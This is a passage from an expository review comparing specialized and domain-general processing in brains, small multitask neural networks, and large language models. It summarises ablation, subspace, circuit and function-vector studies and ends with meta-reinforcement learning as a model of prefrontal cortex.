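For the analogy with artificial networks, the practice studies suggest that a general system may be most needed while a task is new or its rules keep changing. When people repeat a task in a consistent form, specialized systems that require less attention may later take over at least part of it. Some specialized regions in adults, perhaps including the area that becomes selective for written words, might then handle tasks that once needed deliberate control.

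A brain has to perform a task while it is still learning it. The frontoparietal network can do a new task slowly and with effort before a specialized pathway is ready. An artificial network usually has no such fallback at the start of training, so it gives wrong answers until training corrects them. Specialized pathways can therefore form in an artificial network without a general system performing the task first, so finding them would not show that a general system had ever existed.

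The changes in these studies also happened within a person's lifetime, in brains that kept learning. Most AI models' weights stay fixed during use, so a model that handles the same request 30,000 times does not develop a shortcut as the car sorters did. Riesenhuber argues that moving a skill out of the prefrontal cortex lets the brain use it as a building block for new skills, and that current AI models lack this ability. Training could still produce shortcuts before a model is released, though how training divides the work between stored responses and search is a separate theoretical question.

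Ordinary multi-task training also gives a network one task per example, so the network gains nothing from being able to do two at once. From Musslick and Cohen's account, we would therefore expect a good deal of sharing between tasks. If the network develops separate parts anyway, the cause is more likely to be interference between tasks during learning, as in the seed experiment, than a need to multitask.

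## Small artificial networks trained on several tasks

Small artificial networks are useful for studying specialization because researchers can control its possible causes. They choose the tasks, the architecture and any penalties applied during training, and they can train hundreds of networks that differ in only one of these.

### Twenty tasks in one network

Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a single network on 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys. The network was recurrent, meaning its 256 main units pass activity to one another and can hold information after a stimulus has gone. It received two kinds of stimulus, each pointing in a direction around a circle, and a signal to wait. It also had 20 rule inputs, one for each task, and the experimenters switched on the one for the current task. The network answered by indicating a direction.

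| Task | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Go | Respond in the direction of the stimulus |
| Anti | Respond in the opposite direction |
| Delayed Go | Remember the direction, then respond in it |
| Decision 1 | Choose the stronger of two stimuli of kind 1 |
| Delayed Decision 1 | Do the same when a delay separates the two stimuli |
| Context Decision 1 | Choose the stronger stimulus of kind 1 and ignore kind 2 |

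Yang's team mixed the tasks in random order during training, then measured each unit's task variance, which is how much its activity during a task changes from one stimulus to another. A unit that distinguishes left from right during Go but not during Anti has high variance in the first task and low variance in the second. The team grouped units with similar patterns of variance across the 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters.

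Removing the clusters one at a time impaired different sets of tasks. One cluster mattered for the Anti tasks, and two others mattered for decisions, one for each kind of stimulus. Another mattered for both simple decisions and tasks that required remembering one stimulus and comparing it with the next. The clusters therefore corresponded to processes that several tasks need, rather than to individual tasks.

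One group of units handled stimuli of kind 1, a second group handled kind 2, and a third received signals from both. Without the first group, the network failed at Context Decision 1 but could still do the other decision tasks. Without the third group, it did worse at all the decision tasks. The rule input for Context Decision 2 inhibited the first group, so only the relevant stimulus had much influence on the decision.

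Yang and colleagues also tested whether the network could do a task when given the rule inputs for other tasks. In place of Delayed Anti's own rule input, they gave the network Anti + (Delayed Go − Go). The subtraction removes what the two Go tasks have in common and leaves the delay. The network did Delayed Anti well with this combination but failed without the subtraction. The same arithmetic did not work for tasks that involved matching one stimulus to another.

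### Patterns of activity that several tasks reuse

Clusters show which units a group of tasks shares, but not how those units perform the tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined this in similar networks trained on 15 tasks. A network's activity at any moment can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. While the inputs stay the same, the weights determine where the point moves next, and the places where it comes to rest are called fixed points.

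A network can store a direction using a ring of fixed points. The stimulus pushes the network's activity towards one spot on the ring, and the activity stays there when the stimulus disappears. Driscoll and colleagues found such a ring in a network that had learned two memory tasks, one requiring a response in the remembered direction and the other in the opposite direction. While the stimulus was present, the activity moved to a different place in each task. After that, the network used the same ring in both tasks to store the direction of the coming response.

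To check that it was the same ring, the researchers changed the rule input from one task to the other in small steps. The fixed points moved smoothly instead of disappearing and reappearing elsewhere. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif. Tasks that needed similar computations tended to share motifs, while a few tasks had their own. The method is better at finding sharing than at ruling it out, because a sudden jump along one path between two rule inputs does not exclude a smooth change along another.

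Motifs also explain why removing a cluster affects some tasks and not others. In one network, removing a particular cluster barely changed the response to a stimulus but stopped the ring from turning into a position where it could influence the output. The removal therefore affected only tasks with a delayed response.

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large, without the random noise that they had added to the others. These networks still shared motifs, so a lack of precision or of room for duplicate motifs can't be the main reason for the sharing.

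Sharing also made new tasks easier to learn. The researchers trained networks on every task except one, which required remembering a direction and responding in the opposite direction. They then kept the existing weights fixed and trained only the connections from a new rule input. The networks learned the missing task quickly. Networks trained on just two earlier tasks, one that required the reversal and one that required the memory, did about as well. Networks that had never learned the reversal were much slower, and those with no earlier training did worst.

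### Faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) asked whether training alone can produce the separation between faces and objects that brain scans show. Their network learned to recognise 1,714 people and 423 categories of object, according to Miao (2025), who did further experiments on it. Miao removed filters from the last layer that scans the image to find which ones mattered for each task. A filter is a set of units that detect the same feature in different places. The "face" filters were the 20% whose removal most impaired face recognition, and the "object" filters were those whose removal most impaired object recognition.

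Dobs and colleagues found that the network separated the two tasks, although nobody had assigned any part of it to faces. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the early stages remained general and the dedicated parts appeared in later stages, much as they do in the brain. Kanwisher, one of the researchers, concluded that the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like".

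The network specialized without an infant's tendency to look at faces or any pressure to save energy. But the experimenters gave it a large set of faces and made telling them apart a separate task, and children receive no such training.

### Why counting specialized units can mislead

The clusters Yang found depended heavily on the activation function, the rule that converts a unit's total input into its activity. Softplus keeps activity positive with no upper limit, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. Networks with softplus usually formed many clusters, while most with tanh formed only two, the fewest the analysis allowed. This might suggest that the tanh networks had not divided their work.

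*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) shows why this conclusion does not follow. Suppose a network has two units and performs two tasks. Task A depends on a signal *a*, which is the only thing that varies during that task, and task B depends on a signal *b* in the same way. The first unit's activity is *a* + *b* and the second's is *a* − *b*. Both units vary as much in one task as in the other, so neither is specialized. The output recovers *a* by adding the two activities and halving the result, and *b* by subtracting the second activity from the first and halving the result.

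| What the experimenter removes | Signal left for task A | Signal left for task B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *a* | *b* |
| Either unit | *a*/2 | *b*/2 |
| The direction in which both units rise together | 0 | *b* |
| The direction in which one rises as the other falls | *a* | 0 |

Removing a unit harms both tasks equally, but removing a direction in the units' joint activity (a one-dimensional subspace) eliminates one task and spares the other. The tasks use completely separate directions, though they share the same units.

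Saha and colleagues looked for such hidden boundaries in networks with 256 units that had learned 11 of Yang's tasks. They compared Anti and Decision 1, two tasks with no computation in common. First they scored each unit by subtracting its variance in one task from its variance in the other and dividing by the sum. They counted a unit as specialized if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning that its variance was more than three times as large in one task as in the other.

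They then disabled the parts assigned to each task while the network was running and calculated a double dissociation index. The index is the smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones. If disabling the Anti part lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on Anti and 10 on Decision 1, and disabling the Decision part lowers it by 50 on Decision 1 and 5 on Anti, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The index approaches 1 for a perfect dissociation, and any negative result counts as 0.

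| Activation function | Specialized units | Index for chosen units | Index for rotated subspaces | Index for more flexible linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 74% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 30% | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

A rotation keeps all directions at right angles. The more flexible maps could also stretch and slant the space, within limits, which helps when two signals lie along directions that are not at right angles. In the tanh network, even a computer search for the best division of the units reached only 0.08. Both kinds of subspace did much better, but the separation was still far from perfect and weaker than in the softplus network.

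A flexible enough search for subspaces might create a separation that the network does not use. Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways. For pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as Decision 1 and its delayed version, the best index they found was about 0.05 with softplus and almost zero with tanh. They also trained ten other networks to judge either motion or colour, depending on a cue. Flexible maps fitted to the right answers gave an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers and less than 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. The method therefore seems to find separations that already exist.

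In the motion and colour networks, as in the face area, a decoder can find information that the system does not use. A single direction in the networks' activity accounted for about 77% of the variation in motion strength, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and had little effect on colour.

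Counting specialized cells in a brain can mislead for the same reason. A prefrontal cortex full of neurons with mixed selectivity might still represent two tasks in different subspaces of their activity. In the multiple-demand network, arithmetic and colour naming could use the same cells but separate subspaces.

Studying brain damage does not solve this problem, because strokes and magnetic pulses disable cells rather than subspaces. In the two-unit example, losing either unit would look like damage to one general ability, even though the tasks share only the units that carry them. The loss of fluid intelligence after damage to the multiple-demand network could partly reflect many separate computations mixed together in the same tissue. The domain-general view could still be right, since Tafazoli and colleagues looked at subspaces in trained monkeys and found a colour code shared between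 tasks.

### What pushes networks towards separate parts

Driscoll and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of the activation function. Computations that might interfere with each other do best in subspaces at right angles. Two patterns of activity are at right angles when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. If no entry can be negative, every product must be zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns. If entries can be negative, two patterns can be at right angles and still share units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Preventing negative activity therefore tends to force separate computations into separate units, especially when training also penalises high activity.

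This explanation is incomplete, because Yang's team also tried a version of tanh that never goes below zero, and most of those networks also formed only two clusters. Both versions of tanh level off at 1, while softplus keeps rising, so the upper limit may matter too. Real neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and Yang and colleagues consider functions without an upper limit more realistic.

Penalising connections can also produce separation. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers to calculate *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) from two numbers, *a* and *b*. Training also penalised the total absolute size of the weights. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers this penalty as much as reducing another from 1 to 0.9, so many small weights disappear. A penalty on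 squared weights would fall by only 0.01 in the first case and by 0.19 in the second, so it would do little to eliminate small weights.

The researchers silenced each weight in turn to see which calculations it affected. They then scored how strongly the influence of the important weights was concentrated on single calculations. At the end of training, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first layer changed much less and still served several calculations. The penalty on squared weights produced larger and less specialized parts.

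Shi and colleagues could also rebuild a calculation the network had learned by joining some of the parts they had extracted, without retraining. However, they had given each calculation its own block of outputs, so the tasks were already separated there. The deep layers may have specialized partly because they were close to those separate outputs. The last layers of the face and object network also specialized most, and its two tasks also required different answers.

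The space and energy that a brain's connections take up depend on their length as well as their number. Shi and colleagues cite evolutionary simulations by Jeff Clune and others (2013), in which selection for less wiring helped modular networks to emerge. Saha and colleagues point out that when a function has its own cells, any region that needs the function can connect to those cells alone. A subspace spread across a whole population doesn't save wiring in this way. This could be one reason brains have a face area visible on a scan, while some artificial networks separate their tasks only in subspaces.

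Simulations can include distance by giving each unit a position. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* placed 131 recurrent units at random points around a circle and controlled wiring cost during training. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* used the actual arrangement of human brain regions. Its networks predicted brain activity they had not been trained on, while networks without a spatial layout did not. They learned only one task, so they show that geometry shapes activity but not that it separates tasks.

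Dividing a network's wiring into modules does not guarantee that each module has its own function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that modules specialized only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when resources were limited. Even then, the degree of specialization changed over time as information moved between modules. Driscoll's large networks are consistent with this, since they did not develop a separate copy of a motif for each task when given more units.

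Separable tasks do not always produce specialized units either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes a memory task with two independent streams of information. Networks developed mixed selectivity on this task unless training also discouraged two groups of units from carrying the same information. The networks with mixed selectivity did not separate the streams by unit, but given Saha's results, they may have kept them in different subspaces.

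How far a network separates its tasks depends on how similar they are, at every level of analysis. Driscoll's networks shared motifs between tasks with similar computations, and none of the methods could separate Saha's overlapping pairs. Separation also depends on the order of learning. Yang's team trained some networks on one task after another, protecting the weights that earlier tasks relied on. Most units then took part in both context tasks, as neurons in the monkey frontal eye field did in similar experiments. Networks trained on all their tasks at once may therefore divide them more cleanly than a brain that learns its tasks one by one.

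### Whether any network grew a flexible controller

These networks contain many specialized components and many shared ones, but none of the studies found a clear counterpart to the multiple-demand network. A shared component, such as a ring that stores a direction or the group of units that served all of Yang's decision tasks, does the same job for several tasks. It can be necessary for all of them without working out which components the situation requires and activating them, as a controller would.

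It is hard to distinguish a controller from a widely shared component by removing units, because losing either would impair many tasks. Measuring task variance might miss a controller altogether, because a unit that signalled the current task but kept the same activity whatever the stimulus would score zero in every task, however much the network depended on it.

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, come closest to finding a general core beside specialized parts. They used rewards to train networks on five kinds of choice, including between two goods, between two risky offers and among three goods. The input connections estimated what each offer was worth, and competition among the recurrent units selected the best one. When the researchers removed all the recurrent connections, the networks still carried information about value but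 could no longer choose. The main patterns of activity for value and choice were the same across tasks, and choosing among three goods added another pattern.

Like the orbitofrontal cortex, this core resembles part of an optimizer, but it only compares options that the experimenters supply. All five tasks are economic choices, so the core is general only within one domain. It is much less general than a system that responds to arithmetic, mazes and colour naming.

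Most of these networks had little need for a controller. In the experiments by Yang, Driscoll, Saha and Battista, an input cue identified the task. Driscoll's networks received the cue throughout each trial, so they did not have to keep the current rule in memory. In Yang's context tasks, the connections from the cue did much of the routing by inhibiting the group of units that handled the irrelevant stimulus. Shi's networks did not have to select a task because they calculated all five answers at once.

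The networks did not need a controller for new tasks either. When a network learned a new task through a new rule input, the training algorithm adjusted that input until it activated the right combination of motifs. When Yang's network performed Delayed Anti using a combination of other tasks' rule inputs, the experimenters chose which ones to add and subtract. A person reading the instructions for a new task has to make these decisions unaided, and the multiple-demand network is especially active at that time.

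A fairer test would withhold the task cue, as Tafazoli's experiment did with monkeys, so that the network had to infer the task from its successes and failures. The tasks would need to differ as much as arithmetic and colour naming do, and each would need an easy and a hard version. A set of units or a subspace would be evidence for a controller if removing it harmed performance on the hard versions of all the tasks but left the network able to do the easy ones.

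## Large language models examined with methods from brain research

A flexible controller should be easiest to find in a network that performs tasks as different as arithmetic and understanding a story. The small networks did not perform such varied tasks, but large language models do. Researchers have therefore begun to study these models with tools from brain research, such as localizers and deliberate damage.

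Most large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next.

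### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks. Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. After "The keys on the table", for example, the next word should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". In other pairs, the model had to say whether a rubber duck or an iron chain would float, or how somebody felt after winning or losing a competition.

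To find the units that mattered for each task, the team used attribution patching. This method estimates how much a model's preference for the correct answer depends on the difference in a unit's activity between the two prompts:

score = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the preference responds to a small change in the unit's activity. Suppose a unit's activity is 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is the difference in activity times the gradient, or 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A unit that detects the plural but has no influence on the verb has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero. The method is approximate, but it scores every unit at once, and each of these models has more than a million units in its feed-forward parts alone.

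The researchers scored only the feed-forward units, at the last token before the answer, and kept the top 0.1% for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain, which means that two such tasks shared about 23% of their top units. For tasks in different domains, it averaged 3.0%, or about 6% of top units shared.

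Next, the team took the top units for one task and changed their activity while the model performed a second task. They set each unit to the activity it would have had on the second task's alternative prompt, which kept the activity within its normal range but supplied the wrong information. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

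| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

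The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, because its 20 tasks account for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points. The social result is the weakest, and its difference in accuracy losses was not statistically significant. But the overall pattern appeared in all six models, which came from four families.

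In one demonstration, the team asked a model how a rubber band left for days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled a larger set of language units, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they disabled physical-reasoning units instead, its sentences were grammatical but its conclusions were wrong.

### Ruling out shared vocabulary

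Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, for instance, and social problems mention people and feelings. The groups of units might therefore reflect the topic of a prompt rather than the reasoning it requires.

Han's team tested this by sorting the tasks into four groups, first by shared units and then by how similar their prompts were in wording or meaning. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Sorting by shared units scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Topic explains part of the grouping, but apparently not all of it.

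In the same analysis, GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million weights, did well on the language tasks but failed the reasoning tasks, usually because it ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. Its units showed a division between language and everything else, but not among the three kinds of reasoning.

The GPT-2 result makes it unlikely that the datasets alone produced the groups. However, attribution patching identifies units that make a model answer two prompts differently, so there are few to identify in a model that answers both the same way. Testing a model with intermediate abilities would show more about when the separation develops.

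The match with the brain also depends on how the researchers labelled the tasks. They assigned each task to a domain based on what neuroscientists know about the corresponding brain network, but they acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested directly against brain responses.

### Interference and the cost of energy

Han and colleagues think the models handle these domains in separate units because this reduces interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may require working out a motive and the path of a bullet at the same time, and the two could be confused if the same units carried both. Interference can also occur during training, when a change to the weights that improves arithmetic damages something the model has learned about emotions.

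This explanation is plausible, but the study examined trained models and did not vary interference during training. Interference also doesn't fully explain why the separation appears in individual units, since small networks can keep tasks apart in different subspaces of the same units.

There is stronger evidence that specialization can arise without pressure to save energy. The models specialized even though a standard transformer uses about as much computation whichever units are active. Brains might still specialize partly to save energy.

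Han's team treat the similarity between models and brains as convergence, like echolocation, which bats and whales evolved independently. But language models learn from text that people wrote, which may already reflect how human thought is organized. The models are therefore better evidence that specialization can arise without pressure to save energy than that every intelligent system would divide its work in the same way.

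### Localizers for language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to brain imaging. They gave ten models the same kind of localizer test that researchers use to find the language network in people, with 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords. They then selected the units in the residual stream whose activity differed most between the sentences and the nonword strings.

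Disabling a selected 0.125% of a model's units clearly reduced performance on three sets of language tests, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. With 1% disabled by the same selection, models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox". The selected units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, as the brain's language network does.

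The results for reasoning were mixed. The researchers looked for a multiple-demand network by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, which is closer to the brain studies than Han's method because it varies difficulty. They disabled the top 1% of units identified this way and tested the models on 4,914 mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. If these units played a role similar to that of the multiple-demand network, disabling them should have hurt performance most on the hardest questions. Only three of ten models clearly showed this pattern. A localizer for thinking about other people's beliefs succeeded in four of ten.

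The models had at most 13 billion weights, so larger ones might show clearer specialization. But even a consistent result would not have shown that the units were domain-general, because both the localizer and the test used mathematics.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) also criticises the language result. Some units in these models are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. A localizer that looks for large differences in activity is likely to pick these units, and setting them to zero may disrupt a model on any task. Comparing them with random units doesn't solve the problem, since a random sample will contain few of these outliers.

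Damaging the language units left the models unable to do any task given in words, whereas people with severe aphasia can often still reason. The models may have failed because they could no longer process the question or because the damage was general. Han's experiment partly avoids this problem, since disturbing its language units had almost no effect on reasoning tasks, which were also given as text.

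A newer study, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026), compares the layout of specialized regions in models and brains. The researchers started with a model of 3 billion weights that handles text, pictures and sound. They gave its units positions on a flat sheet and trained it further, with an added penalty that encouraged neighbouring units to respond similarly. The penalty stands in for the burden of long connections in the brain.

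Clusters that responded to faces, places, speech and other content then formed on the sheet. When the researchers suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the part that processes pictures, the model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces but could still identify bodies, scenes and objects.

The model also had a region that AlKhamissi and colleagues call a multiple-demand network. They found it by comparing mathematics questions with questions about false beliefs and outdated photographs. The mathematics questions differ from the others in content as well as difficulty, so the region may respond to mathematics rather than to difficulty. The experiments they describe in detail disable or stimulate visual regions and do not establish whether the multiple-demand region matters for other kinds of hard problems.

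### Circuits for grammar and for other uses of language

Hanna's team compared whole circuits rather than individual units. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. The team searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance while the rest of the model received information from an alternative prompt. This is a stricter test than ablation alone because it shows that the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task.

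They did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights each. Five tasks depended on grammar or word meanings, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet". The other five involved using language to recall facts, compare numbers or keep track of objects and people.

In people, a single language network handles both grammar and word meanings. The models showed no comparable network. Circuits for two grammar or word-meaning tasks had a median overlap of 15%, compared with 11% between one of those circuits and a circuit for another use of language.

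A second measure separated the two groups better. The team ran the circuit for one task on another task and measured how much of the full model's performance it kept. When both tasks involved grammar or word meaning, the median was 11%. For pairs from different groups, it was 1% or 5%, depending on which group the circuit came from. Circuits for similar tasks can evidently perform each other's tasks to some extent, even when they share few connections. But 11% is poor performance, so this is weak evidence for a single language system.

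The difference from Han's results may come partly from the choice of tasks. Four of Han's eight language tasks tested agreement, three between a noun and a word such as "this" or "those" and one between subject and verb. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that language models use the same units for different kinds of agreement. Han's team also compared only the top 0.1% of units, while Hanna and colleagues included as many connections as a circuit needed to do its task.

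Hanna's team found that every task's circuit included the feed-forward part of every layer, and that connections between these parts made up most of what the circuits had in common. They call this shared structure an "MLP backbone", after the multi-layer perceptron, another name for the feed-forward part.

The backbone may look like a general system only because the analysis had low resolution. One feed-forward part contains thousands of units, so two tasks can depend on the same part but use different units, just as two tasks can activate different neurons in one voxel. When the team analysed individual units, they generally found little overlap between circuits.

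### Similarity to the brain and the question of mechanism

Many studies compare models and brains by measuring alignment. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes the usual method. People in a scanner read or listen to language, and a model processes the same text. The researchers fit a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's activity, then test it on text they did not use for fitting. Alignment is the correlation between the predicted and actual brain activity.

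In September 2026, Murphy objected that alignment between models and brains does not identify a mechanism. For example, if one machine multiplies numbers by repeated addition and another looks up the answers in a table, a formula could predict the second machine's output perfectly from the first's, although they work in different ways. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) also distinguishes whether a model's features predict brain activity from whether the brain uses the same algorithm.

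Ablation only partly resolves this objection. It can show that a model uses certain units for a task, whereas a high alignment score might come from information that the model represents but doesn't use. But ablation doesn't show what those units compute. In the multiplication example, damaging either machine's only working part would stop it from multiplying, even though the two machines work differently.

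Han's main result doesn't depend on alignment scores, because it comes from comparing how tasks group together in models and in brains. If the task labels are right, the models and the brain have a similar division of labour. To show that they also share a mechanism, researchers would have to work out the steps by which units in each domain produce an answer, then find evidence that neurons carry out similar steps.

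### Whether Han's method could find a general system

Han's team used only formal reasoning tasks to represent the multiple-demand network and didn't compare hard problems with easy ones across the four domains. Their study therefore didn't test for a system that helps with any difficult problem.

The scoring formula could also fail to detect such a system. For example, a network might multiply the activity of two units, *x* and *c*. Unit *x* carries a number from the prompt, 16 in the original and 15 in the alternative. Unit *c* has an activity of 1 whenever the task is arithmetic, which lets the number through to the output.

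| Unit | Activity on original | Activity on alternative | Gradient | Score | Output if the unit is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 16 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The network needs both units, but *c* scores zero because its activity is the same for both prompts. Any component that sets up a task identically for the two prompts will also score zero, however important it is. This is an inference from the formula, and Han's team did not test it.

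Their ablation also misses the importance of *c*, since replacing its activity with its value on the alternative prompt changes nothing. The team also set units to zero or to their average activity, which would reveal the importance of *c*, but they did this only to units that attribution patching had already selected.

In some pairs the instruction itself changed, for example from sorting numbers in ascending order to sorting them in descending order, or from asking which object is easier to stack to asking which is harder. A control component that represented these instructions could therefore receive a high score. Comparing such pairs across domains might reveal shared control that the full set of tasks obscures.

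Han's team found more overlap when they included more units. With the top 5% for each task, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Two random sets that each contain a proportion *p* of all units would overlap by about *p*/(2 − *p*), or 2.6% for the top 5%. The chance level is probably higher here because only units with positive scores could qualify, but it would still be only about 5% if half of all units did. Some units therefore seem to matter in several domains.

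Han and colleagues interpret the additional units as less specialized and less important. These units might do routine work, such as formatting an answer as required.

The models also had to answer immediately. People solve difficult puzzles in several steps, and language models can do something similar by writing out their reasoning. A system that organizes those steps might contribute little when the next token has to be the answer.

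### Searches for shared control

The attention heads that Han's analysis left out are a reasonable place to look for shared control, because they determine which earlier information reaches each token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, trained a small transformer called BERT on five language tasks. They removed the 30% of its heads that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on all five. The table gives the results for the task of judging whether a sentence answered a question.

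| Heads removed | Accuracy on the question task |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Random heads | 85.1% |
| Most important for the question task itself | 57.5% |
| Most important for recognising paraphrases | 60.8% |
| Most important for judging whether one sentence implies another | 61.4% |
| Most important for sorting news by topic | 69.4% |
| Most important for judging whether a review is positive | 74.0% |

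Li's team emphasise specialization, since performance on each task fell most when that task's own heads were removed. They also found that the separation was weaker between similar tasks. But removing other tasks' heads also hurt performance substantially, and much more than removing random heads did. Many of the important heads must therefore serve several tasks. These shared heads might control how the model does each task, or they might just help it read. All five tasks depend on understanding text, and the tasks with the most similar effects require comparing two sentences.

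Research on function vectors provides more specific evidence of a shared control signal. Suppose a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "big, small" and then gives the word "fast". A language model can infer from the examples that it should answer "slow", without any change to its weights. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines how the model represents the task it has inferred.

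"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" reports that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task a model is performing. Averaging each of these heads' outputs over many prompts for the same task, then adding the averages together, gives a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream while the model processes a different prompt, one with no examples, often makes the model perform the task. For example, a vector for opposites could make it answer "slow" when it sees only "fast".

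The method worked for a range of tasks and models and had the strongest effects in the middle layers. The vectors often contained information about the possible answers, but that information alone was not enough to reproduce their effect. To some extent, adding vectors for simple tasks produced a vector for a more complex task. This resembles the arithmetic with rule inputs in Yang's small network, except that the language model forms its own representation of each task from examples.

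Later work finds similar task representations by other methods. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes task vectors, which researchers take from the residual stream instead of from selected attention heads. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), vectors from these two sources seem to capture similar information, and both tend to work only when taken from certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer.

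*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) looks for heads whose output during a task differs most from their usual output on ordinary text. Unlike Han's method, this comparison can detect a head that sets up the task identically for every problem, because that head's output would still differ from its output on ordinary text.

Function vectors are good evidence of routing because the vector identifies the operation and later layers apply that operation to the particular word. The vector's role is similar to that of unit *c* in the multiplication example, although it selects among many tasks. There is no sign that the heads find an answer by comparing alternatives, so these results do not show learned optimization. Triggering a simple word task also doesn't show whether the heads matter more on hard problems.

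It is less clear that one set of heads controls everything a model does. Todd's team used a common set of heads for different tasks, but the study of just-in-time representations chose the heads separately for each task. *Weight Patching* (2026) examined six kinds of instruction in models with 3 to 13 billion weights and found that very few of the most important heads and units were common to all or most of the six. *Weight Patching* still infers a shared mechanism, in which some components detect the instruction, others collect the information and others carry out the instruction. The models may therefore organize these tasks in the same way while using mostly different parts for each.

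## A simulated prefrontal cortex that learns how to learn

A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt and adapt to it without any change to its weights. A much smaller network can adapt similarly using rewards, and its designers have proposed it as a model of the prefrontal cortex. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) point out that AI systems of the time needed the equivalent of thousands of hours of play to master a video game, while people grasp the basics of a new game in minutes. One explanation is that people have learned how to learn.

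### Training the network and freezing its weights

The full study, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and six colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a system tries actions and an algorithm changes the system's weights to make rewarded actions more likely.

The simplest task was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The recurrent network played one pair for a series of trials and then moved to a new pair with new probabilities. On each trial, it received its previous action and the reward that followed. It then output the probability of choosing each machine and an estimate of the reward still to come.

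During training, the algorithm calculated a prediction error:

prediction error = reward received + estimated later reward − reward expected

Suppose the network predicted a reward of 0.5 and received 1, with no later reward. The error is +0.5, so the algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the same choice more likely in the same situation.

After the network had trained on many pairs of machines, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on new pairs. It still tried both machines at first and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for the problem. It took longer to settle when the machines paid out 60% and 40% of the time than when they paid out 75% and 25%.

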